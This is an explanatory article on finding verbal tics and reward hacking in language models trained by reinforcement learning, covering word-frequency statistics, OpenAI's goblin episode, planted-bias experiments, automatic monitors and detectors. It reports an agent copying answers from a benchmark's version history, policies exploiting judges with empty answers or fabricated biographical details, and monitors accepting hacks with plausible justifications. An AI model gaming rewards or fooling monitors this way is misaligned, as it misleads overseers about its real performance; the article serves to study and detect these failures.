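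The method comes from *Fightin' Words* (Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn, 2008), a political science paper that compared the words Democratic and Republican senators used in debates about abortion. Subtracting one party's word frequencies from the other's mostly picked out common words, with "to" as the most Democratic and "the" as the most Republican. Ratios favoured rare words instead. The odds of a Republican using a form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which is informative, but the ratio for "April", which is not, was even higher at 7.4. Both measures ignore chance variation in the counts, and dividing by the standard error corrects for that.

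It doesn't solve everything, as these invented counts per million words show:

| Word | Policy | Reference model | Log-odds ratio | z with α = 0.5 | z with pooled counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "the" | 52,000 | 50,000 | 0.04 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| "goblin" | 110 | 40 | 1.0 | 5.5 | 3.3 |
| "thoghtwise" | 110 | 0 | 5.4 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| "bankruptcy" | 5 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The z-score rightly puts "bankruptcy" last, but it puts "the" first, because in a million words even a 4% change is too large to be chance. Requiring a minimum ratio as well, say 1.5, removes such entries. Many programs instead remove a fixed set of common words, called stop words. Monroe and his co-authors advise against this, since it would have removed "her" from their analysis of a debate about abortion.

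The third row shows a more serious problem. A word that the policy uses 110 times and the reference model never uses is an obvious tic, yet with α = 0.5 it ranks below "goblin" because the zero count makes the standard error very large. *Steering Language Models Before They Speak* (2026) smooths with counts pooled from both bodies of text. The last column adds each word's pooled count to both sides, which moves "thoghtwise" to the top. A separate list of the words that the reference model never used is just as easy to make.

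With a vocabulary of 20,000 words, chance would give about 450 of them a z-score above 2, but probably none above 4, so 4 is a sensible cut-off for a first look. The bottom of the list is also worth reading because it contains the words that training has made rarer. If "perhaps" and "I think" are there, the policy may have become overconfident.

The standard error also assumes that each use of a word is independent of the others, which is often false. One long story about goblins could account for all 70 extra mentions. *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* (2024) avoids this by counting the share of documents that contain a word. This works well when the two models' answers are about equally long. But if the policy's answers have doubled in length, nearly every rare word will appear in more of them. Checking both the share of answers and the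 rate per million words guards against both problems.

It also helps to run the comparison on two unrelated sets of prompts and rank each word by the lower of its two z-scores, as *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) does with two benchmarks. A word that is distinctive only because of one benchmark's subject matter then ranks lower.

### How OpenAI traced the goblins

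The fullest public account of such an investigation is OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times and asked colleagues to include them in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming.

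OpenAI didn't publish the underlying counts, so outsiders can't calculate a z-score. ChatGPT produces so much text that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the figures come from live use, where people may have asked the two versions about different things.

OpenAI points out that a single mention of a goblin was harmless and could even be charming. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected phrases that users had reported, such as "sensible little goblin" and "because ovens are filthy little goblins". Gizmodo reported that by the release of GPT-5.4 in March 2026, some users were complaining that the word came up in "almost every conversation".

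OpenAI investigated again and found that the mentions were concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", a rate per response about 78 times that in the rest of ChatGPT. The Nerdy system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the conversation, included an instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". That explains some of the mentions, but not why they became more common with successive releases, so OpenAI suspected that training for the personality was amplifying them.

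OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs from the same task that contained neither. One reward, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, consistently favoured the creature words. It scored the outputs containing them higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

That percentage is not conclusive, because OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets it audited or how much higher the scores were. The smallest number of datasets that could give 76.2% is 21, with 16 favouring creatures. If each dataset were equally likely to go either way, at least 16 of 21 would favour creatures about 1.3% of the time. Comparing outputs from the same task rules out differences in topic, but an answer with a goblin in it is probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favour playfulness. Rewriting an answer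 without the goblin and scoring it again would distinguish a preference for goblins from a preference for playfulness, as a later section describes.

OpenAI also does not say whether people or a model assigned the Nerdy reward. Mother Jones describes the scores as rankings by human evaluators, but OpenAI's account does not confirm this.

### Beyond the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without that prompt. The researchers therefore tracked how often creature words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. As an invented example, if mentions rose from 2 to 10 per hundred Nerdy answers, they might have risen from 2 to 10 per ten thousand ordinary ones. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones, which is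 plausible because the same network writes both.

Repeating the count for each system prompt takes little extra work and also shows where to look for a tic. In this example, a reader would need to read only a few dozen Nerdy answers to notice the goblins, but several thousand ordinary ones.

The habit could then also spread through fine-tuning. Developers often reuse a model's own rollouts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. If the reward has made the word "goblin" common in the rollouts, it gets into the examples, and the next model is already more likely to use it when its own reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as related tics.

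This loop undermines the comparison with the reference model. If the reference model has already learned to mention goblins from its fine-tuning data, its counts may be nearly as high as the policy's, which would give "goblin" a low z-score. In that case, an older model or text written by people is a better baseline.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March, and the creature words became rarer in GPT-5.4's answers. It also removed the reward that favoured them and filtered examples with creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s ‘goblin’ problem* (2026) quotes a user who found that the model kept calling software bugs gremlins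 and goblins.

The remedy for GPT-5.5 in Codex was an instruction never to mention goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) quotes the instruction, which became public in late April. OpenAI published its explanation on 29 April.

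About four months passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. The first count showed that the word was spreading, but OpenAI's account mentions no comparison of rewards at that stage. Comparing rewards in November, when two suspicious words had already been identified, might have kept the goblin references out of GPT-5.5's training.

It is also unclear whether a ranked list would have found these habits sooner. OpenAI counted "goblin" because somebody had noticed it. An automatic ranking would have included the word even if nobody had noticed it, but perhaps below hundreds of others whose frequency had changed for good reasons.

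### "Delve", "nuanced" and preference training

Juzek and Ward (2024) used similar counts in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* to find out why language models overuse words such as "delve". They started with 26.7 million abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more common between 2020 and 2024. They went through the words with the largest increases and set aside those with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained words. They kept the 21 that GPT-3.5 also used significantly more than people did when it wrote abstracts.

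Both the manual step and the comparison with GPT-3.5 were necessary. "Mash" had become ten times as common for no obvious reason, but ChatGPT isn't known to overuse it.

Finding the cause was harder. The 21 words weren't especially common in several large bodies of text that resemble training data. Juzek and Ward also found no support for a popular theory that the words came from the varieties of English that labellers speak, such as Nigerian English. A test on two versions of Llama 2 suggested that fine-tuning or human feedback contributed, but an experiment on people's preferences was inconclusive, partly because participants had become wary of "delve".

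The follow-up is closer to the method described here. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave two versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 abstracts and had them write the rest. The Base version was trained only to predict text, while the Instruct version also went through instruction tuning, preference training and safety training. Each wrote more than two million words. A program reduced the words to their dictionary forms and tagged their parts of speech, so that "to run" and "a run" counted separately.

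Juzek and Ward ranked the words by percentage increase. The z-scores below are rough estimates from their published rates, assuming that the lowest rate in their list, 0.6 per million, means a single occurrence.

| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase | Approximate z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "nuanced" | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 4 |
| "firstly" | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 8 |
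| "underscore" (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 9 |
| "radar" | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 3 |
| "theanine" | 0.6 | 10.7 | 1,663% | 3 |
| "secondly" | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 9 |

By percentage, "radar" ranks almost level with "underscore", and "theanine", a compound found in tea, ranks ahead of "secondly". By z-score, "radar" and "theanine" fall well below the real habits. Juzek and Ward found that a few of the abstracts were about radar. Only the Instruct model had kept to the subject, so its use of the word reflected an improvement. Giving both models the same prompts had not prevented this false alarm.

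The researchers then tested whether people prefer the overused words. They had Llama write many versions of the same abstracts and selected 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had far more of these words than the other. Most participants came from African countries, because AI companies often recruit labellers in the Global South. Across 4,039 ratings, participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

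Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but that holds only if the ratings are independent. They also report an extremely significant result from a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs. However, the test behind that result compares the share with zero, when the relevant comparison is with 50%. From their figures, the share is only about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which is weak evidence of a preference.

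"Nuanced", the word with the largest increase, doesn't fit the explanation either. Participants chose the version with more overused words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced". Perhaps readers had learned to associate the word with chatbots by then, as Juzek and Ward suggest. But even if we take the 52.4% preference at face value, it corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.1 points under the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 0.1, a gap of that size would lead the optimal policy to multiply a feature's odds by about 2.6, whereas "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. Preference training remains a likely cause of overused words, since nearly all of those that Instruct favoured over Base were also more common in its output than in the human-written abstracts, but the experiment doesn't establish how much of the increase preference training explains.

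### Comparing with human writing

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use human writing as the baseline. They had each model write 2,000 pieces of fiction, then divided the frequency of every word, word pair and three-word phrase by its frequency in human text. For gemma-3-12b, an open model from Google, the character name "Elara" appeared at 85,513 times the human rate. The phrase "heart hammered ribs", left after the program deleted common words, appeared at 1,192 times the human rate.

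These ratios depend heavily on how rarely people use a word. Almost nobody names a character Elara, for example, so the denominator for that name is tiny. The ratios also don't identify the stage of training that produced a habit. But because they compare the model with human writing, they can reveal habits inherited from the reference model. Models from the same family had similar lists, and lists differed between families, so each model needs its own count.

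Paech and colleagues also suppress the phrases they find. When a banned phrase appears during generation, their sampler goes back to where the phrase began, lowers the probability of its first token and samples again. This can block thousands of phrases without harming the writing, but it slows generation by 69% to 96%. A second method fine-tunes the model at the points where banned phrases begin. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the training makes "Nadia" or "Freya" more likely than "Elara". This removed 83% to 92% of the banned phrases from gemma-3-12b's output and lowered writing quality by less than 1%.

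Like the instruction in Codex, these methods change the output but not the reward. If a reward model gives higher scores to text containing "Elara", further reinforcement learning could bring the name back, or promote whichever name scores next highest.

### Probabilities instead of counts

Counting only registers words that a model has written. A habit that appears in one answer in 10,000 may not show up in a sample at all, but the model's probabilities may already have shifted. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for such shifts in the logits, the scores that a model gives to every possible next token before it turns them into probabilities. They run the original and fine-tuned models over the same ordinary web text and calculate, for each token v at each position,

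Δ(v) = logit of v in the fine-tuned model − logit of v in the original.

They list the tokens with the largest increases at each position, then rank tokens by how often they appear in these lists. If a model has learned about baking cakes, "cake" may get a boost even in an unrelated article.

This is closely related to the log-odds ratio. If the probability of "goblin" rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000 and the other tokens keep their relative chances, its logit rises by about 1.01 relative to theirs, the same figure as in the example with counts. But Kocher and colleagues can measure the rise at every position, whether or not the model writes the word there.

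On models with planted biases, a single pass found tokens related to roughly a third of the biases, with no hint about what to look for. The method can also find unintended habits. One model had learned false facts about cakes and computer code from synthetic documents, and a version of the method that groups related tokens produced a cluster of fragments in capital letters from the documents' headings. The method needs both models' logits, which companies often don't release, and the two models must split text into the same tokens. A developer comparing a policy with its own reference model normally meets both requirements.

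Other measures of change in probabilities can easily miss a tic. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning against a verifier. At every position in the trained models' answers to competition mathematics problems, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the original and trained models' next-token probabilities. This measure is a symmetric relative of the KL divergence and runs from 0 to about 0.69. It was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO, a training method with no KL penalty, and at more than 98% under the more conservative SimpleRL.

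The few positions that changed had a large effect on accuracy. When the team replaced a small fraction of the original model's tokens with the trained model's choices as it wrote, accuracy gradually rose to the trained model's level. Substituting the original model's choices into the trained model's output removed the gain.

A policy's wording can still have problems at the other positions. A rise in "goblin" from 1 in 10,000 to 2.75 in 10,000 adds only about 0.00002 to the divergence at that position, which would count as near zero, but over millions of words it would still produce the 175% rise. The divergence measures how much the whole prediction has changed, so it is good for finding turning points in an answer but poor for finding rare words.

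Divergence depends on context, so it can reveal changes that word counts miss. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at the positions that had changed a lot, but nearly all its other occurrences had hardly changed, so a total count would hide the difference. The changes were also larger on average at the beginning of an answer and, to a lesser extent, at the end. These results come from mathematics, but chat answers have stock openers and closing offers of help in the same places, so it makes sense to count words in the first and last sentences separately.

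Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions than reinforcement learning did. A comparison like Llama Base against Llama Instruct includes both kinds of training, so many of the differences may be unrelated to reward.

### Frogs, and habits without a word

A person, or at least a careful second program, will need to check the context of most entries at the top of any list. When OpenAI checked its group of creature words, most uses of "frog" were legitimate. A reader can settle this for a given word by taking 50 mentions at random and counting how many are in answers about the thing itself. If 45 of the 50 mentions of "frog" are in answers about frogs, the word can come off the list. Skipping this check could do harm, because a filter that deletes every training example containing "frog" would also delete biology lessons.

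The opposite error is missing a habit because it is spread over many words. A policy that mentions a different creature each time may not mention any one of them often enough to produce a high z-score. Adding up the counts for a whole category solves this, but somebody has to think of the category first. OpenAI began with two creatures and found the others only after investigating further.

Some structural habits show up in word counts. "Firstly" and "secondly" near the top of Juzek and Ward's list suggest that Instruct had learned to number its points. If the program counts punctuation and formatting marks as separate items, it will also detect extra bold text, bullet points and question marks. Extra question marks might reveal policies that have learned to stall with clarifying questions, as Cursor's did.

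Other structures consist of words too common to stand out in word counts. Paech and colleagues found that some models use sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" 6.3 times as often as people do. The program that deletes stop words before counting phrases would delete most of that pattern. The researchers counted it with a search pattern written for the purpose, so they had to know about it beforehand.

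Some of the worst hacks have no characteristic wording. The function that returned three Roman numerals contained only ordinary code. A policy that has learned to agree with its users will agree in different words each time, because it takes those words from what the user has just written.

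## Can a language model do the reading?

A language model may recognise habits that a word count misses, and it can read far more rollouts than a person can. OpenAI's Codex did some of this reading when it compared outputs that mentioned goblins with outputs that didn't. By then somebody had told it which words to look for, and it is harder to find a habit that nobody has noticed.

### A reader inside the training run

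Baldo and colleagues built a system called Dynalize that looks for such habits and corrects the reward during training. Every five steps, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 of the 512 rollouts from the previous step, two chosen at random from each of 16 prompts. It also gets each rollout's score from the reward model and a label giving the sign of its advantage. It looks for a flaw that the reward model favours and that occurs in answers to at least two prompts.

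GLM 5.2 writes the flaw up as a penalty, and a second pass discards it if an existing penalty already covers it. From then on a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every rollout against the whole list, and the reward becomes

r(x, y) = r_RM(x, y) − λ · Σⱼ hⱼ(x, y),

where r_RM is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, and hⱼ is 1 if the answer triggers penalty j and 0 otherwise. With λ = 0.5, an answer that scores 2 and triggers three penalties gets 0.5. Penalties that no longer apply to any rollout drop off the list.

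The reader sees only a little over 1% of the run. If a habit is equally common for every prompt and appears in 10% of answers, a single reading has about an 84% chance of showing it under at least two prompts. For a habit in 1% of answers, the chance is only about 4%. But there are about 40 readings in 200 steps, so at least one of them would probably show even the rarer habit under two prompts. GLM 5.2 might still not recognise it.

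The researchers trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on two tasks. In the first, it wrote a counsellor's next reply to a patient, and the reward model was trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the second, it wrote short stories, and the reward model was trained on people's preferences between stories. To estimate true quality, the researchers used two outside benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

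| | Counselling, reward model only | Counselling, Dynalize | Stories, reward model only | Stories, Dynalize |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark, best checkpoint | 3.69 | 3.92 | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Benchmark, final checkpoint | 3.37 | 3.80 | 54.8 | 60.5 |
| Reward-model score late in training | 1.00 | 0.92 | 12.19 | 10.93 |

With the reward model alone, the benchmark score peaked and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Stopping early would have avoided the decline, but even the best checkpoint from those runs scored lower than Dynalize's last one.

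The policies trained on the reward model alone picked up obvious habits. In counselling, the share of replies that opened with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, almost every story contained the word "galactic" by the end of training, whatever the prompt. Habits also appeared in the reasoning, which the reward model never scored. The share of reasoning traces that named r/WritingPrompts, the online forum where the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%.

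One printed example shows what the counselling scores mean. A patient says that irritation with a family member "kinda took over". The policy trained on the reward model alone begins "Okay — so here's what I'm hearing", recaps the conversation at length, and offers three exercises to try at brunch. The Dynalize policy begins with "Got it." and then asks what the patient did, said or felt as the irritation built up. One of the penalties covers filler openers such as "Nice." and "Okay, so", and "Got it." may be the same habit in different words. Counting openers in the final policy's replies would settle whether it is.

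### How far to trust the penalties

GLM 5.2 proposed the penalties, played the patient in MindEval and scored both benchmarks, so the policy may only have learned to produce what GLM 5.2 scores highly. Baldo and colleagues checked this for counselling by having two other models rate the same conversations. Late in training, Dynalize led by 0.46 and 0.64 points in these models' ratings, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's. They report no such check for the stories, which have the same problem. Each condition had only one run, and all the benchmark scores came from language models rather than clinicians or readers.

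Some of the penalties on the list also overlap. Five of the 20 counselling penalties concern explanations that the patient didn't ask for, with titles such as "Unwarranted psychoeducation inflation" and "Unprompted psychoeducation mini-lecture". The second pass was supposed to remove such overlaps. If several of these penalties are active at once, a reply with one unrequested explanation loses half a point for each penalty, which is a lot when the average reward-model score is about 1.

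Some of the penalised behaviours may also not be flaws. Several penalties target replies that restate what the patient said, but counsellors are often taught to do this, and the psychologists whose preferences trained the reward model may have liked it for good reason. Dynalize lets a language model decide which of their preferences to override. The benchmark results suggest that it mostly chose well, at least as judged by other language models.

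Baldo and colleagues then tried to fix the reward model itself. They built about 15,000 new comparisons in which the preferred answer had a high score and triggered no penalties, while the other answer triggered at least one. They added these to the original 30,000 or so and retrained. The new reward model was about as accurate as the old one on test comparisons (78.6% versus 78.5%), and training a policy against it still raised the policy's reward score while its MindEval score fell.

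They report, fairly, that the policy exploited the new reward model in mostly different ways, but about six of the 15 penalties from the new run closely match old ones, including those for stacked questions, multiple-choice questions and restating the patient's words. The retraining therefore left some known hacks in place, and the policy also found new ones. Training the policy in multi-turn conversations with a simulated patient didn't prevent the hacking either.

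### Planting a bias on purpose

Nobody knows how many habits Dynalize overlooked, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its reward models. In the CHERRL environment, Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by adding a flaw of their own. One judge scores each answer against the task's rubric. A second judge looks only for the planted feature. The policy trains on the sum:

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0).

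The researchers record both parts, so they can tell when the policy begins to collect the bonus instead of improving its answers. The rubric score lacks the planted bias, but it isn't free of bias, since it also comes from a language model (both judges are Qwen3.5-27B). Two of the researchers scored a sample of answers by hand, and their scores differed from the rubric score by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

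The four planted preferences were for certain words or phrases, polite or reassuring closings (tone), self-praise, and a three-part layout. The researchers ran each preference once on each of the two datasets, and six of the eight runs produced hacking. The exceptions were tone on VerInstruct (the instruction-following dataset) and layout on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that in these two runs the policy, Qwen3-4B, produced the feature too rarely to learn from the bonus before training ended.

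They define the start of hacking as the first step when the average bonus passes a threshold and the feature is common among the highest-scoring answers. Because any threshold is arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the step that came up most often.

The start varied from step 68 to step 478. To explain this variation, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, which is the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer has it. For example, if 10% of good answers and 17% of bad ones contain self-praise, the odds ratio is about 0.54.

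| Planted preference | Dataset | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tone | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |
| Layout | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |

Training makes good answers more common, so features that accompany them also become more common early on. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so training towards better answers discouraged it, and the policy took much longer to find the bonus.

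Six runs is a small sample, and the odds ratios depend on the period measured. Over the first 30 steps instead of 60, the ratio for layout on VerInstruct rises to 1.01 and the ratio for words on HealthBench falls to 0.78. This reverses their order, although the HealthBench hack began 210 steps earlier. The contrast between self-praise and the rest is more convincing.

### Predicting which flaw comes first

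A more direct predictor is how often the policy stumbles on a flaw and gets paid for it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on maths problems against judges that sometimes accept empty answers such as "{" or "Thought process:". For each such pattern they calculated its exposure before training began:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × share of these that the judge accepts.

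With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3 accepted answers per step. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern also had the highest acceptance rate in six of these runs and the highest frequency in two.

This is compatible with the CHERRL result. CHERRL's second judge rewards nearly every instance of the feature, so exposure there depends mainly on frequency, and a feature that accompanies good answers becomes more frequent before the bonus has much effect. Lyu and colleagues also found exploitation only on hard problems, where a trick that the grader accepts is often the only success in its group. That supports the earlier argument that hacks spread more easily when the policy can't do the task.

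The method would let a developer check for likely hacks before training by sampling the starting policy and testing the judge. But it needs a list of patterns to look for. Lyu and colleagues took theirs from earlier work, and they had to fine-tune the policy to produce the patterns, because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers contained any of them. Exposure also predicts only the first hack. In several runs, another pattern later overtook it, one that the judge accepted more often.

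### Finding when a habit began

Wang and colleagues also used CHERRL to test automatic readers. Their detection agent gets the prompts, outputs, overall scores and rubrics from each step of a run, but not the separate bonus. It can open any step, use Python to count features of the outputs, and keep notes on its hypotheses. When it succeeded, it compared early and late outputs, identified a possible pattern, measured how common that pattern was at steps in between, and narrowed the search to the steps where the pattern became more common.

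One comparison was between the agent and a fixed monitor, which used the same Qwen model to read three outputs at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The monitor also saw the policy's reasoning, but it judged each step separately and couldn't go back to other steps. Another comparison used Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, with the Qwen model in place of Claude.

| Run | Reference start | Detection agent | Claude Code with Qwen | Fixed monitor |
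| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 332 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 383 | 341 | 283 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 86 | 96 | missed |
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 75 | 91 | missed |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | missed |

The detection agent found the hack in all six runs, and its estimate of when the hack began was off by 20 steps on average. Most of that error comes from the layout run, where the habit grew so gradually that its start falls anywhere from step 301 to step 443, depending on the threshold. Claude Code also found all six hacks, so much of the advantage over the fixed monitor, which did no better when given the scores, probably comes from being able to compare steps freely. For example, a medical answer that ends by inviting the user to "feel free" to ask more looks normal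 until one sees that answers from 50 steps earlier rarely ended that way.

The agent was better at telling when a hack began than at naming it. In the HealthBench run with planted words, it called the problem "length inflation", although the evidence it cited was the phrase "feel free". In the tone run, it reported padding with meta-commentary, and a version based on another Qwen model reported verbosity. The quoted evidence is more useful than the labels, because a penalty based on the labels would have targeted length and left the rewarded phrases alone.

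On the VerInstruct run with planted words, an exploratory version using an older Qwen model compared only the first and last steps. It recognised that the last outputs were hacked but put the start of the hacking at step 631 instead of 116. The main agent tended to make similar mistakes when the researchers allowed it only a few tool calls.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that human auditors shouldn't read only the latest high-scoring outputs. By then the habit may be everywhere, and those outputs don't show when it began. They advise auditors to pick a suspected habit, measure it at widely spaced training steps, find where it rises, and read closely around that point. A convincing report would include early answers in which the habit is rare, the period when it rose, and later answers that show training still rewards it.

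They also state several limits. Each run had a single planted bias and the same small policy, and in the successful cases they describe, the hacks left clear traces in wording or layout. Subtler hacks may need outside evaluation or human readers, and the agent's confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. They tested the detectors only on the six runs with hacking, although two runs without hacking were available, so nobody knows how often the agent would raise an alarm about a healthy run.

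### Comparing large sets of transcripts

Coding agents' transcripts are harder to read because a single one can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts docent*. It introduces Docent, a tool that helps investigators who already have some behaviour in mind. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool for investigators who don't yet know what to look for.

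Hodoscope breaks each transcript into individual actions, such as running a command or editing a file. A language model summarises each action without task-specific details, so that searching for a function looks the same in any code base. The tool places the summaries on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together, and highlights areas where one group of transcripts has more actions than the others. The groups might be different models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. A person clicks on the highlighted areas, reads a few actions, and decides whether anything is wrong.

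This turned up a previously unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark that asks agents to rewrite code removed from a project. The project's version history still contained the original code. The model MiniMax-M2.5 stood out on the map because it often looked through this history, and Zhong and colleagues found that it was copying the answers. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12.5 points each. These scores are consistent with a test of as few as 16 tasks, in which case MiniMax-M2.5 lost five tasks and the others two each. The smaller drops could partly be chance, although all five models' scores fell.

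Hodoscope also saves a lot of reading. Zhong and colleagues measured how many actions a person would have to read, in Hodoscope's suggested order, before reaching the first confirmed exploit.

| Transcripts | Hodoscope | Random order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commit0 | 1 | 6 |
| SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs | 3 | 29 |
| ImpossibleBench, tasks that can't be solved honestly | 4 | 91 |

Comparing groups works only if some group behaves differently. If every model had copied from the version history equally often, the comparison would not have revealed the copying. The word counts had the same weakness when the reference model had already learned to mention goblins. In a training run, the natural groups to compare are the policy and the reference model, or early and late checkpoints. The published tests, however, used benchmark transcripts rather than training rollouts.

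Automatic detectors also seem to benefit from comparison. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that detection on coding transcripts improves when the detector sees contrasting groups of them. The finding comes from *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026).

A list of differences doesn't always help readers. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) analysed training runs in Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They used summaries by language models together with sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activations into features that people can often interpret. The analysis uncovered a surprising reward hack, and automatic tests rated 90% of the grouped features as significant. But in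 two user studies, most of the language models' hypotheses, and even some features that seemed interesting, were potentially worse than useless to people.

### Cost and false alarms

Reading a finished run is cheap. In CHERRL, the detection agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, which cost about five cents. Claude Code with Anthropic's Opus model cost $1.56, and the fixed monitor cost less than a cent. The training experiments in the same paper took about 2,000 GPU-hours. Dynalize costs more because a judge has to check every rollout, about 100,000 in a 200-step run. Baldo and colleagues acknowledge this overhead but don't give a figure.

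False alarms are a bigger problem if a person has to follow them up. Quan and colleagues had six language models classify 5,021 examples from several sources as hacking or clean. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrongly flagged 2.2% of the clean examples, the lowest rate, and GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3%. Even at the lower rate, most flags can be wrong when hacks are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 rollouts are hacks and the detector catches 90 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 2.2%, it also flags about 218 honest rollouts, so only about three in ten flags are correct. With a rate of 35.3%, it flags about 3,500 honest ones, and fewer than 3% of flags are correct.

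Long transcripts with tool use were harder. The four strongest models with complete results were 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two such datasets than on the rest, and the share of hacks they caught fell by 25 to 28 points. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ from the rest in the kinds of hack they contain, among other things.

A language model's occasional mistakes matter less when it looks for a pattern across many rollouts than when it classifies them one at a time. Dynalize requires evidence from at least two prompts, and the CHERRL agent counts a suspected habit at many steps, so an isolated mistake does little harm. Consistent mistakes are more harmful because they can change what the policy learns. If Dynalize's judge regularly mistakes warmth for empty praise, warm replies lose half a point and the policy learns to be cold.

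### Blind spots that the reader shares with the judge

A language model may overlook a hack for the same reason that the judge rewarded it. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an action in which an agent read the official fix for a bug from the version history. The model called it "a routine investigation step" and recognised the problem only after reading a report of the exploit. Adding descriptions of hacks found with Hodoscope to weaker judges' instructions improved detection somewhat. *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision*, an online post about the tool, adds that monitors often accept an agent's sophisticated justification for a hack, possibly because developers train agents and monitors in similar ways.

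CHERRL can't measure how often a reader misses hacks because it shares the judge's biases. Its judges and detection agent all use Qwen models, but the second judge rewards words like "empower" because its instructions tell it to, and the agent doesn't have those instructions. If Qwen models favored the word without being told to, the agent might mistake an increase in "empower" for better writing. Using a reader from a different model family than the judge reduces this risk, but models from different companies may still share biases.

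Detecting some hacks also requires knowledge that neither the judge nor the reader has. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), a policy learned to write biographies for a reward with three components, including detail and correctness. When no monitor intervened, the detail score rose from 0.30 to 0.96 while correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11, and the overall score still looked high. The policy filled its sentences with exact dates, institutions and award years in brackets, many of them false. A language model could easily notice the brackets, but to a person or model without reference material, the text looks like a well-researched biography.

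## How do you check that the reward really pays for a pattern?

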